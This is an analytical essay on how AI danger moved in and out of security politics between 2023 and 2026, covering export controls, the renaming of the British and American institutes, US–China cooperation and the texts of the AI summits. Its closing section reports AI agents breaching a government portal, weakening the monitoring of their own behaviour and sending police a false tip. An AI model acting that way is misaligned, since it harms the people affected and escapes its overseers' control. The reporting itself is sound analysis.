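Officials used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this strained the law. The letter cited a provision on military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also treated access to a model as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but Fable's users see only its answers, never its weights or code. The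 government might reply that a rival can train its own model on large numbers of those answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review considers that argument weak, since the rules do not treat releasing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner as an export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the bureau has controlled exports of encryption tools and security software for decades. Using these controls against a commercial product already on sale was new. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* blames this on the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to improvise with powers meant for other purposes.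 Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", which would have made the decision a matter of normal politics.

The order involved secrecy, haste and stretched powers, but no public claim that anyone's survival was at stake. Officials made their case to each other and to one company, so outsiders had no argument to answer. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, describes the June measures as a further "securitisation of frontier AI" that quietly takes the question of who may use these models out of open politics. Publicity changed this somewhat. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and a company sued on June 23. The administration lifted the restrictions on June 30. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration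 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, attributes the reversal to a Commerce Department review and Anthropic's work with the government. The sequence fits Hansen's point about exposing hidden practices, but there is no evidence that the publicity caused the reversal.

Some observers blamed Anthropic's own warnings. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who accused the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made a similar point more mildly. If they are right, warnings about the technology helped to produce a measure against foreigners, which would fit Sears's expectation that the national story prevails. But officials may have acted on the reported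 flaw alone.

The voluntary review did not become more open afterwards. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the June restrictions turned voluntary review into required oversight because developers had seen what could happen to them. The White House called the restrictions "a last resort".

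| Measure | How officials decided | Position in early December 2026 | Emergency or routine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls since October 2022 | Public rules and licences | In force | Routine administration of a security claim |
| Sales of H20 and H200 chips, 2025 | Deals between the president and a company | Administration later tightened controls elsewhere | Closer to trade bargaining |
| Pre-release review of AI models, June 2026 | Executive order with classified benchmarks | Running on an unpublished framework | Formally voluntary, but secret |
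| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Confidential letter, effective within hours | Lifted after 18 days | Emergency |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Public rule, in force before comments | In force; comments open until January 2027 | Routine form, security direction |

The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights on the government's control list. Officials who want to restrict another model will therefore need a new rule or another individual letter. The June measures dealt with what AI models can do, but the directive restricted access to them by nationality. It did not cover American citizens with bad intentions, who lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish American users from foreign ones.

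## Replacement: one AI threat takes the place of another

The June 2026 directive turned a worry about what AI models can do into a ban on foreign users. AI politics since 2023 can look like a larger version of the same shift. In 2023 scientists and company heads warned that AI endangered humanity, and by 2025 the White House was talking about beating China. If the threat from China pushed out the threat to humanity, this was replacement in Hansen's sense, and nobody has answered the 2023 warnings.

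### Turkey's neighbours

Hansen's cases for this form come mainly from Turkey. In October 1998 Turkey threatened Syria with war for sheltering Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group fighting the Turkish state. Syria expelled him and promised to stop helping the group, and relations improved quickly. In *From conflict to cooperation*, Aras and Karakaya Polat (2008) found that Turks had begun to see formerly "dramatized" disputes with Syria and Iran as normal political issues. They linked this change to democratization in Turkey and thought the change gave Turkish policymakers much more freedom to act in the region.

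Hansen classes this as replacement because the study also shows other issues becoming security matters as Syria and Iran stopped being treated as threats. One was northern Iraq, where the PKK had bases and Ankara feared that a Kurdish state might emerge after the American invasion of 2003. Pinar Bilgin, whom Hansen also cites, describes a related change in Turkey after 1999, when some groups in society took up the language of security themselves, applied it to other issues, and presented European Union membership as the solution. Bilgin doesn't claim that this had to happen.

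### Behnke's claim that a new enemy always follows

Andreas Behnke thinks replacement has to happen. His *No way out* (2006) replies to Claudia Aradau, who had looked for a politics of emancipation beyond the reach of emergency powers and sovereign authority. He objects that she underestimated how far security constitutes politics. His argument starts from Schmitt's friend–enemy distinction, under which a community cannot give up one enemy without finding another. He also draws on David Campbell and Michael Dillon, who showed how states keep renewing their national identities by talking about danger. In his words, which Hansen quotes, threats that no longer stir people give way to "more powerful and stirring imageries".

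The claim is hard to refute because every government always treats something as a threat, so an observer can always call one of those threats the successor. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* also questions Behnke's use of writers like Campbell. These writers stress how hard it is to get past the division between self and other, but they also look for ways to do so, as Behnke did in his earlier work.

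An observer can check whether replacement describes a particular case without accepting the general claim. The new threat must have followed the old one, the old one must have receded, and there should be some link between them, such as officials or institutions that turned from one to the other.

### Europe's own past as the enemy

Wæver's account of Europe complicates Behnke's picture. He argued that the "Other" of today's Europe is its own past. Politicians justify integration by warning that the continent could fall back into wars between its states. This is a security claim without a foreign enemy, and it makes other security claims harder to sustain. If a government says that a neighbour's treatment of a minority threatens national survival, it looks as if it is bringing the past back.

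Hansen thinks that fear of a community's own past may even require people to examine their own conduct, which fear of a foreign army does not. She leaves open whether a past can hold a political community together as an enemy does. The case leads her to ask whether a new threat differs in kind from the old one. In Turkey it differed mainly in location. Syria had seemed dangerous to Turkey partly because it helped the PKK, and northern Iraq came to seem dangerous partly because the PKK operated from there.

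### Britain's institute: from "Safety" to "Security"

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute will not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It will gain a team that works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images, and will partner with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle promised to protect "our citizens – and those of our allies" from people who would turn AI against the country's institutions, whereas the founding mission had mentioned humanity and no opponent.

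But Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Citing the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led, he wrote that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse AI. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the renamed institute's first grant programme, which offered researchers up to £200,000 for work that included "oversight and control" of highly capable systems.

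Observers disagreed about the change. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), from a regulatory news service, described an institute that would monitor crime as well as existential risks. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from a research group critical of the industry, described a government turning towards defence and national security. MLex's reading fits Kyle's letter better. The institute did stop working on bias and free speech, but governments had not treated these as matters of survival, and Kyle said other programmes in his department dealt with them. He did not add China as a threat either, at least by name, since he told the institute to test models "wherever they come from". Britain added criminals to its list of threats and kept AI itself on it.

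### "Adversary AI systems" in Washington

The American change was sharper. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was accusing earlier officials of making a false security claim, a common way to argue an issue out of emergency politics. But the same announcement gives the centre a long list of security tasks. For this reason, Carvao (2025), who saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory.

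The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" puts dangers that tests can already reveal ahead of forecasts about systems that escape human control. The centre would also compare American AI systems with "adversary AI systems", track international competition, and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

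One of these tasks comes closer to replacement than anything else in the statement. The Commerce Department asked the centre to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Safety researchers had worried for years that any advanced model, whoever built it, might hide harmful behaviour from its developers. The task treats this danger as a threat from foreign adversaries rather than a risk of the technology itself.

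The administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In it, the administration told the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and asked CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. But it kept a section on research into how models work and how to control them, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, and it called for screening of synthetic DNA orders. American officials still prepared for AI to go wrong, but they now explained the problem mainly as an obstacle to national strength.

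### Did one threat leave as the other entered?

The dates do not fit a simple replacement, because fear of China's AI came first. The chip controls date from October 2022, seven months before the extinction statement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* places the change earlier still. In its account, researchers concerned with AI safety had proposed restricting computing power to control who could develop dangerous systems. At first they worried about misuse by anyone, but in 2021 and 2022 the concern "morphed into a focus on China in particular". An opponent of the controls wrote the essay and has reason to present them as a good idea gone wrong. Still, if the account is even roughly right, a replacement did happen among a small group of specialists before the public had heard much about either danger.

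The essay also gives the example of Dario Amodei, whose emphasis changed. In 2017, before he became chief executive of Anthropic, he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By late 2024 he wanted to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment so that democracies would stay ahead. No election can explain that change. But Amodei signed the extinction statement between those dates, so he had added the second fear to the first.

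The change of government explains more of what happened at the American institute. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Lutnick renamed the institute within five months. The new officials had never accepted their predecessors' account of the danger, so they had little to give up. Continuity is clearer in policy towards China, where both administrations kept the chip controls. In the commentary *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the American treatment of AI as a security matter as a structural turn and not a short-term tactic, a view the chip controls support.

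The timing was different in Britain, where Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the institute's old name for seven months before changing it. Kyle wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. The government may also have changed it to stay close to the new administration in Washington, though Kyle does not say so in his letter.

Later events also count against replacement. If the two threats competed for one place, fear of AI should have grown when fear of China eased. Instead, both fears seem to have receded and returned together. In the second half of 2025 Washington sold chips to China, and it had already dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name. In 2026 it began to review powerful models before release and, in November, tightened the chip controls. This is a rough reading of a few events, but it suggests that a common cause, perhaps the models'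 growing abilities, was raising both fears.

Replacement therefore describes the change in American official language better than the change in policy. Even in the language there was little to replace, because the danger to humanity had never led to the emergency measures that full securitization brings. But the kind of threat, which Hansen asks about, clearly changed. In 2023 company heads were warning about products they were building themselves, which resembled Europe's fear of its own past, whereas in the contest with China the fear is of another state.

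### The proposal of a common foe

Some writers want replacement to work in the opposite direction, so that a danger the United States and China share takes the place of the rival country. *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), Thomas Friedman's column in The New York Times, compared Trump's coming visit to Beijing with Richard Nixon's in 1972, when the two countries tacitly allied against the Soviet Union. The new common enemy would be small groups that use AI agents to attack banks or power grids. Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who wrote on AI with Kissinger and Schmidt, told Friedman that the common problem this time "is not another country; it's a technology".

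Nixon's visit to China shows what replacing one threat with another can achieve. Mao had already securitized the dispute with the Soviet Union, so China and the United States had a common enemy before Nixon arrived. The two governments could stop treating each other as the main danger without settling their deeper disputes, including the one over Taiwan. But the arrangement depended on the Soviet threat, and when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, both sides lost a strong reason to overlook their differences.

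Most of the other proposals don't ask either country to stop fearing the other. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Knight and Singer (2026) begin with a similar danger, that an individual anywhere in the world could use a model to design a pathogen or attack a hospital network. They want the two governments to discuss how to test models and build safeguards, but also expect them to "compete fiercely". A month later, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) rejected any easing of chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and called a broad détente on AI "neither realistic nor desirable". Xiao also wanted limited cooperation to keep the competition from getting out of control, and thought strategic trust was out of reach.

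American officials have likewise added the shared danger to their concern about competition with China. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). But he also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). By November he was speaking of "shared risks", and *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him warning in the same speech against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

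The older threat is also still active. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that hackers with links to the Chinese state remain inside critical American infrastructure. It is unclear whether Beijing has accepted non-state actors as the new threat. aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, observed that the official Chinese announcement of the talks gave no details of their scope, while Bessent described them as an effort to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

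### An enemy without a state, or without a will

For Schmitt, an enemy is an organized community of people that could fight one's own. Two such communities can threaten each other, but they can also negotiate and make peace. Clausewitz's test of will also requires both sides to have a will.

Terrorists and criminals can intend harm, but they have no state. Mundie explained to Friedman that the United States and China have long deterred each other in cyberspace because each could turn off the other's electricity. A few people with a laptop have no power grid to lose, so the threat of retaliation does not deter them in the same way. Governments usually hunt such opponents rather than negotiate with them as equals.

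Hansen considers the War on Terror the only possible successor to the Cold War as a macrosecuritization, and sees no room in it for the recognition and accommodation that détente allowed. When it began to recede, Western governments said that Iraq and Afghanistan were stable enough to leave to local forces, but they had not come to accept Al-Qaeda. Her remarks suggest that a shared enemy of this kind might improve relations between Washington and Beijing, but would be much harder to move out of emergency politics than the rival it replaced.

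An AI system beyond human control would be an unusual enemy. If it is dangerous only as a failing dam is, people have nobody to hate or bargain with, and the natural response is engineering. If it pursues its own goals and resists correction, it would behave more like an opponent, though no human community would stand behind it. A hostile AI might give humanity the outside enemy it has so far lacked, which may be why the idea appeals to people who hope for global cooperation. But until such a system exists, governments have to unite against a predicted threat, while Chinese hacking is already happening.

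A danger without a nationality can also become associated with a country, because every model comes from a company based in one. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* cites American government research, which found that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard techniques for bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from it 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. Knight and Singer use these figures to argue for cooperation, but a reader who already distrusts China could conclude that its companies are arming the common foe.

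The same problem appears in a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, worries that a small group could attack one country and make the attack seem to come from the other, and proposes an emergency line between the two governments. Qi Haotian replies that state and non-state actors overlap, since companies, platforms and individual developers often belong partly to both. Michael O'Hanlon doubts that measures against misuse will work unless the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of turning the technology on each other, and he ends by calling for a settlement between China and Taiwan. If O'Hanlon is right, the rivals have to cooperate before they can fight the common enemy that, in Friedman's column, brings them together.

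Wæver's account of Europe offers another model, in which the two governments could fear what their own race might produce, as Europeans fear what their own states once did. Xiao comes close to this in writing that China and the United States must not become "joint contributors" to systemic or even existential risk. Unlike fear of a rival, this fear would direct attention to conduct that each government can change. But Europeans could remember two world wars when they began to integrate, whereas there has been no AI catastrophe to remember, so the warning depends on trust in experts who disagree with each other.

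### Who would bear the new measures

Replacement keeps emergency powers in place but directs them at somebody else. Friedman's list of possible enemies includes terrorists and criminals, but also anarchists and "political groups". Chan suggests that the two countries share information about people who have tried to misuse AI models, including sample prompts and the individuals or groups possibly involved. He includes misinformation among the dangers. Knight and Singer note that Beijing has historically worried most about politically sensitive output. If the two governments never agree on what counts as malicious use, information sharing meant to catch bomb-makers could help China identify its critics.

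The War on Terror provides a precedent. In 2002 the United States designated the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a militant Uyghur group, as a terrorist organization, which Beijing had wanted. China later justified its mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang, as a fight against terrorism and extremism. Washington removed the group from one of its terrorism lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that it still existed. The American designation lent support to Beijing's justification for the detentions, though it did not cause them.

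Other measures would affect people who are not suspected of wrongdoing. Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, sees American and Chinese interests converging on oversight of the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release many of these models, so strict limits would hurt them more than their American competitors, whose best systems are closed. Limits would also affect researchers and small firms that cannot afford to build their own models. Qi warns that rules designed only to restrict access could raise barriers for poorer countries and widen the technology gap. Zheng Lefeng, in the same set of essays, wants something like nuclear non-proliferation for AI, but accepts that governments cannot control software as they control uranium. He would reserve restrictions for the most catastrophic uses.

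Knight and Singer's proposal would burden outsiders the least. The two countries would compare ways of looking for dangerous abilities and keep their findings to themselves. Companies would have to test their models more carefully, but neither government would need a list of suspects or new powers over users. However, the plan gives neither country a reason to take the other off its security agenda.

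## Silencing: AI danger drops out of official language

In replacement, a new threat visibly succeeds the old one, but part of the alarm about AI seems to have dropped out of official language with nothing in its place. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. In New Delhi in February 2026, many of the same governments endorsed a declaration on AI that does not contain the word "risk". This could be silencing, Hansen's fourth form, in which a danger drops out of security talk without being answered or openly debated. Or governments may have come to disagree about the danger and said so, which is ordinary politics.

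### Female fighters in Sierra Leone

Hansen found this form in the political scientist Megan MacKenzie's work on the civil war in Sierra Leone (1991–2002). About 75,000 fighters went through a programme in which they handed in their weapons, left their units and got help in returning to civilian life. MacKenzie's 2007 conference paper *Reconstructing Women?* reports that women and girls had made up an estimated 30% to 50% of the armed groups. But girls made up only 8% of the 6,845 child soldiers who went through the programme. The number of adult women who did so is uncertain. MacKenzie puts it at about 24,000, almost a third of all participants, which would weaken her argument that the programme left women out. IGG, a French institute that studies gender in geopolitics, puts it below 5,000, which fits the figures for girls much better.

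MacKenzie interviewed 25 women who had been with the armed groups. All called themselves former soldiers, and 19 said they had taken part in active combat, but aid agencies listed such women as "camp followers", "abductees" or "sex slaves". Men who cooked or carried loads for an armed group counted as soldiers, while women who did the same work did not. A senior UNICEF official talked to MacKenzie for an hour without using the word "soldier" for the girls. Interviews with 25 people cannot establish how many women fought, but they show that the labels were wrong for many of these women.

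The labels mattered because funding went to issues treated as security concerns. Agencies feared that idle young men would start another war, so they treated the men's return to civilian life as part of keeping the peace and offered them training and apprenticeships. They worried that idle women would turn to prostitution, which they saw as a social problem, and they expected most women to go back to their families. Some organizations encouraged women to marry the men who had raped them, to avoid shame. In a 2009 article on the same case, MacKenzie describes the men as securitized and the women as desecuritized. Agencies treated the women's return as a private matter instead of an issue for normal politics, so nobody was obliged to offer them a programme.

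Hansen asks whether the agencies moved the women out of security or prevented anyone from speaking of them as a security matter in the first place. She answers that the women had been securitized. During the war they belonged to the "combatants" whom everybody treated as a threat, and afterwards the agencies actively left them out of that category. In AI policy too, the term fits only if officials once connected a danger with security and later left it out.

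### A time-out or a buried grievance

Hansen gives two more examples earlier in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, where she asks whether it could ever be right to move an issue straight from emergency mode to the depoliticized end of the scale. She thinks this rarely happens to threats that leaders have spelled out. But she cites Rita Floyd's study of American defence policy, which found that George W. Bush's administration did it with environmental problems that the Defense Department had treated as security matters.

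Hansen's first example is a hypothetical government that treats people with HIV/AIDS as a threat until researchers find an affordable cure. Officials then make the disease a matter of routine management and keep it out of public debate, perhaps because the attention from a debate could make it a security issue again, and because silence protects the funding. Hansen calls this a "strategic time-out". The drawback is that technicians then make decisions that citizens might want to dispute.

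The second example is Yugoslavia. Serbian and Croatian forces committed massacres during the Second World War, and the communist state that followed suppressed discussion of them. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, politicians revived the memory of the massacres to rally their own people against the other side. Hansen claims only that the silence left material politicians could use, and so may have made it easier for each side to treat the other as a threat again. She warns against the popular idea that old hatreds had been "frozen" and then thawed, because it assumes that people had fixed identities all along.

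The cure had solved the medical problem, whereas nobody had dealt with the massacres. Some AI policy resembles the time-out. The renamed British and American institutes kept testing models while ministers talked about growth, and their staff may have found the work easier to protect when it drew little attention. But nobody has found an equivalent of the cure, because developers have no reliable way to control a system much more capable than people.

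### The texts of four summits

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and each produced at least one joint text. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, 28 countries and the European Union saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as Australia's Department of Industry published it, consists of a leaders' declaration with an annex and a longer statement by ministers. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration.

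The table shows how often four terms occur in the main texts. The counts include names such as "AI Safety Summit" but leave out the documents' own titles.

| Text | "Catastrophic" | "Existential" | "Loss of control" | "Safety" | Which of the US, UK and China joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | All three |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | US and UK |
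| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 20 | US and UK |
| Paris, February 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | China |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |

Governments never used the terms "existential" or "loss of control" in these texts, so they could not drop them. At Bletchley they referred twice to "issues of control", a vaguer phrase that covers systems that do not do what people intend. The extinction warning of May 2023 had therefore already become milder when governments first signed a text about it.

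Although the word "catastrophic" disappeared after Bletchley, the ministers in Seoul described the danger in more detail than anyone had there. They wrote of "severe risks" from models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or that could "evade human oversight" by manipulating people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission. They promised to work with companies and scientists on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union joined the statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the meeting but did not join. The ministers had replaced a frightening word with a list of tasks, which is how an issue normally becomes part of public policy.

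Most of this language had gone by the Paris summit. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. But the only risk of AI they named was to "information integrity", and they did not mention the thresholds. Several companies had already published thresholds for their own models, so part of the task had passed from governments to the firms they had meant to oversee. The governments in Paris did not say that they had finished the work or explain why they had stopped. Of the changes in the summit texts, this one comes closest to silencing.

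The word "safety" also disappeared from the New Delhi declaration. The signatories wrote of "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", said it was important to understand "the potential security aspects" better, and recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not mention that some governments had once feared systems that escape human oversight. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated nine days before the signing, already lacked both "safety" and "risk", so the change did not happen in last-minute bargaining at the summit. The draft does not show who decided to leave the words out.

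A less suspicious explanation is that the declaration gave room to governments that had little influence on the first summit's agenda. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes that this was the first summit of the series in the Global South. Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, more than three times as many as at Bletchley. Most of them have no company that builds the most advanced models, and they have reason to care more about access to computing power, training for workers and reliable electricity, which are the subjects of the declaration. But they could have asked for computing power and still kept a paragraph on dangerous models, as the ministers in Seoul had combined safety with "inclusivity".

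The people who had raised the alarm could also still be heard after the danger dropped out of the declarations. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit. In Sierra Leone, women lost the category that entitled them to be heard, while AI scientists kept their posts, their journals and their access to newspapers. The summit governments had also never adopted emergency measures against AI itself. They moved the danger from public policy towards the depoliticized end of the scale, and the connection to an earlier securitization is thin. Hansen's form therefore fits the summits only loosely.

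### Open disagreement in Paris and Washington

US Vice President JD Vance explicitly raised safety in his speech at the Paris summit on February 11, 2025, in order to reject it as the main subject. The Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’* quotes him saying that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit and that his own subject was "AI opportunity". In the Spectator's transcript of the speech, he says that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He justified this position by warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry and arguing that large companies may ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from smaller competitors. He added that this did not mean dropping all concerns about safety.

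Vance's speech was open disagreement rather than silencing, since anyone could answer it, and Europeans did. Adamson and Madhani (2025), of the Associated Press, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks and part of a widening three-way rift over the technology. Experts who dispute the danger itself, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in "AI as Normal Technology", are not silencing it either, because they make an argument that others can test.

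The United States and Britain then declined to sign the Paris statement, though 58 countries did, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Their reasons seem to have differed. Vance's speech is the closest to a public American explanation, and it suggests Washington found the European approach too restrictive. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. So Britain objected partly because the text contained too little about danger. A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained even less about it.

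The repeal of President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is harder to classify. The order's reporting duty for developers was the closest the United States had come to an exceptional measure against AI's own dangers, so there was something to take out of emergency mode, and Donald Trump did so publicly. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, and Trump carried it out on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed an order telling officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to write a plan for American dominance in AI.

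Trump and his supporters argued openly that Biden's AI order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, but they said much less about the reports it required. The repeal listed the order among dozens of others, and neither of Trump's two orders discussed the danger that had led Biden to require the reports. Voters could debate whether the government should regulate AI companies, but nobody in office had to explain how the government would now learn that a new model was dangerous. The repeal was therefore open politics on regulation but closer to silence on the danger. Floyd's case from the Bush years is similar, because a new administration also dropped its predecessor's concern without showing that anyone had solved the problem.

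### Does talk of extinction silence people harmed today?

Some critics make the reverse accusation, that the extinction warning silenced people by drawing attention away from those AI already harms. Their argument is similar in structure to MacKenzie's about Sierra Leone, where treating idle men as the threat to peace led agencies to overlook women.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and society, reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 188 publications after removing duplicates, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers that dealt mainly with the subject. At least two of them read each paper. They found bold claims with little support, and definitions of AI that rested on its becoming conscious or humanlike. Few of the papers considered who owns the technology or how institutions use it. The reviewers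 conclude that such speculation harms current efforts to regulate AI, and want researchers to study how AI is built into society rather than its worst possible outcome. Critics they cite point to neglected problems such as the market power of the largest technology companies and police use of AI against vulnerable groups.

Their evidence on the quality of the papers is stronger than their evidence on the effect of the warnings. They note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so a sample of journal articles may miss the strongest versions of the argument. They mention California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from advanced models, as a case where critics thought lawmakers were being steered towards speculative threats, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. They also claim that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President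 Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Vance's speech in Paris is evidence against this, and Andreessen has been one of the best-known opponents of such warnings.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge in 2025. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophe and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people worry more about catastrophe, but did not make them worry less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that fear of catastrophe does not reduce readers' concern about present harms. The experiments did not measure how legislators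 spend their time or how foundations spend their money, and limits on either can force a choice.

Governments' records suggest that concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms tend to rise and fall together. At Bletchley, the signatories listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights alongside the dangers of advanced models. Biden's order contained provisions on civil rights and workers as well as the reporting duty, and its revocation ended them all. The New Delhi declaration does not mention bias, privacy or human rights, although it should have had more room for them if talk of catastrophe had been pushing present harms aside. The Paris statement fits the critics' view better, because governments dropped the severe risks but kept human rights, gender equality and the future of work. Even so, the people the critics want to protect did not gain much when the larger danger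 dropped out of official language.

### The return of alarm in 2026

The official quiet about AI danger did not last. During 2026, AI companies disclosed that their systems had misbehaved outside the laboratory. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 such cases, most from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. It also reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken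 the monitoring of their behaviour.

Anthropic disclosed in October that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. It judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The company took two months to detect and report this, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

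Employees also spoke out. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention afterwards. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company soon after and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement three years earlier, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

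A poll that month by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. One poll cannot show that alarm was growing, but the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50% in 2025. Public concern stayed about the same while politicians and diplomats talked less about the danger.

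By December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

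### Does the Yugoslav warning fit?

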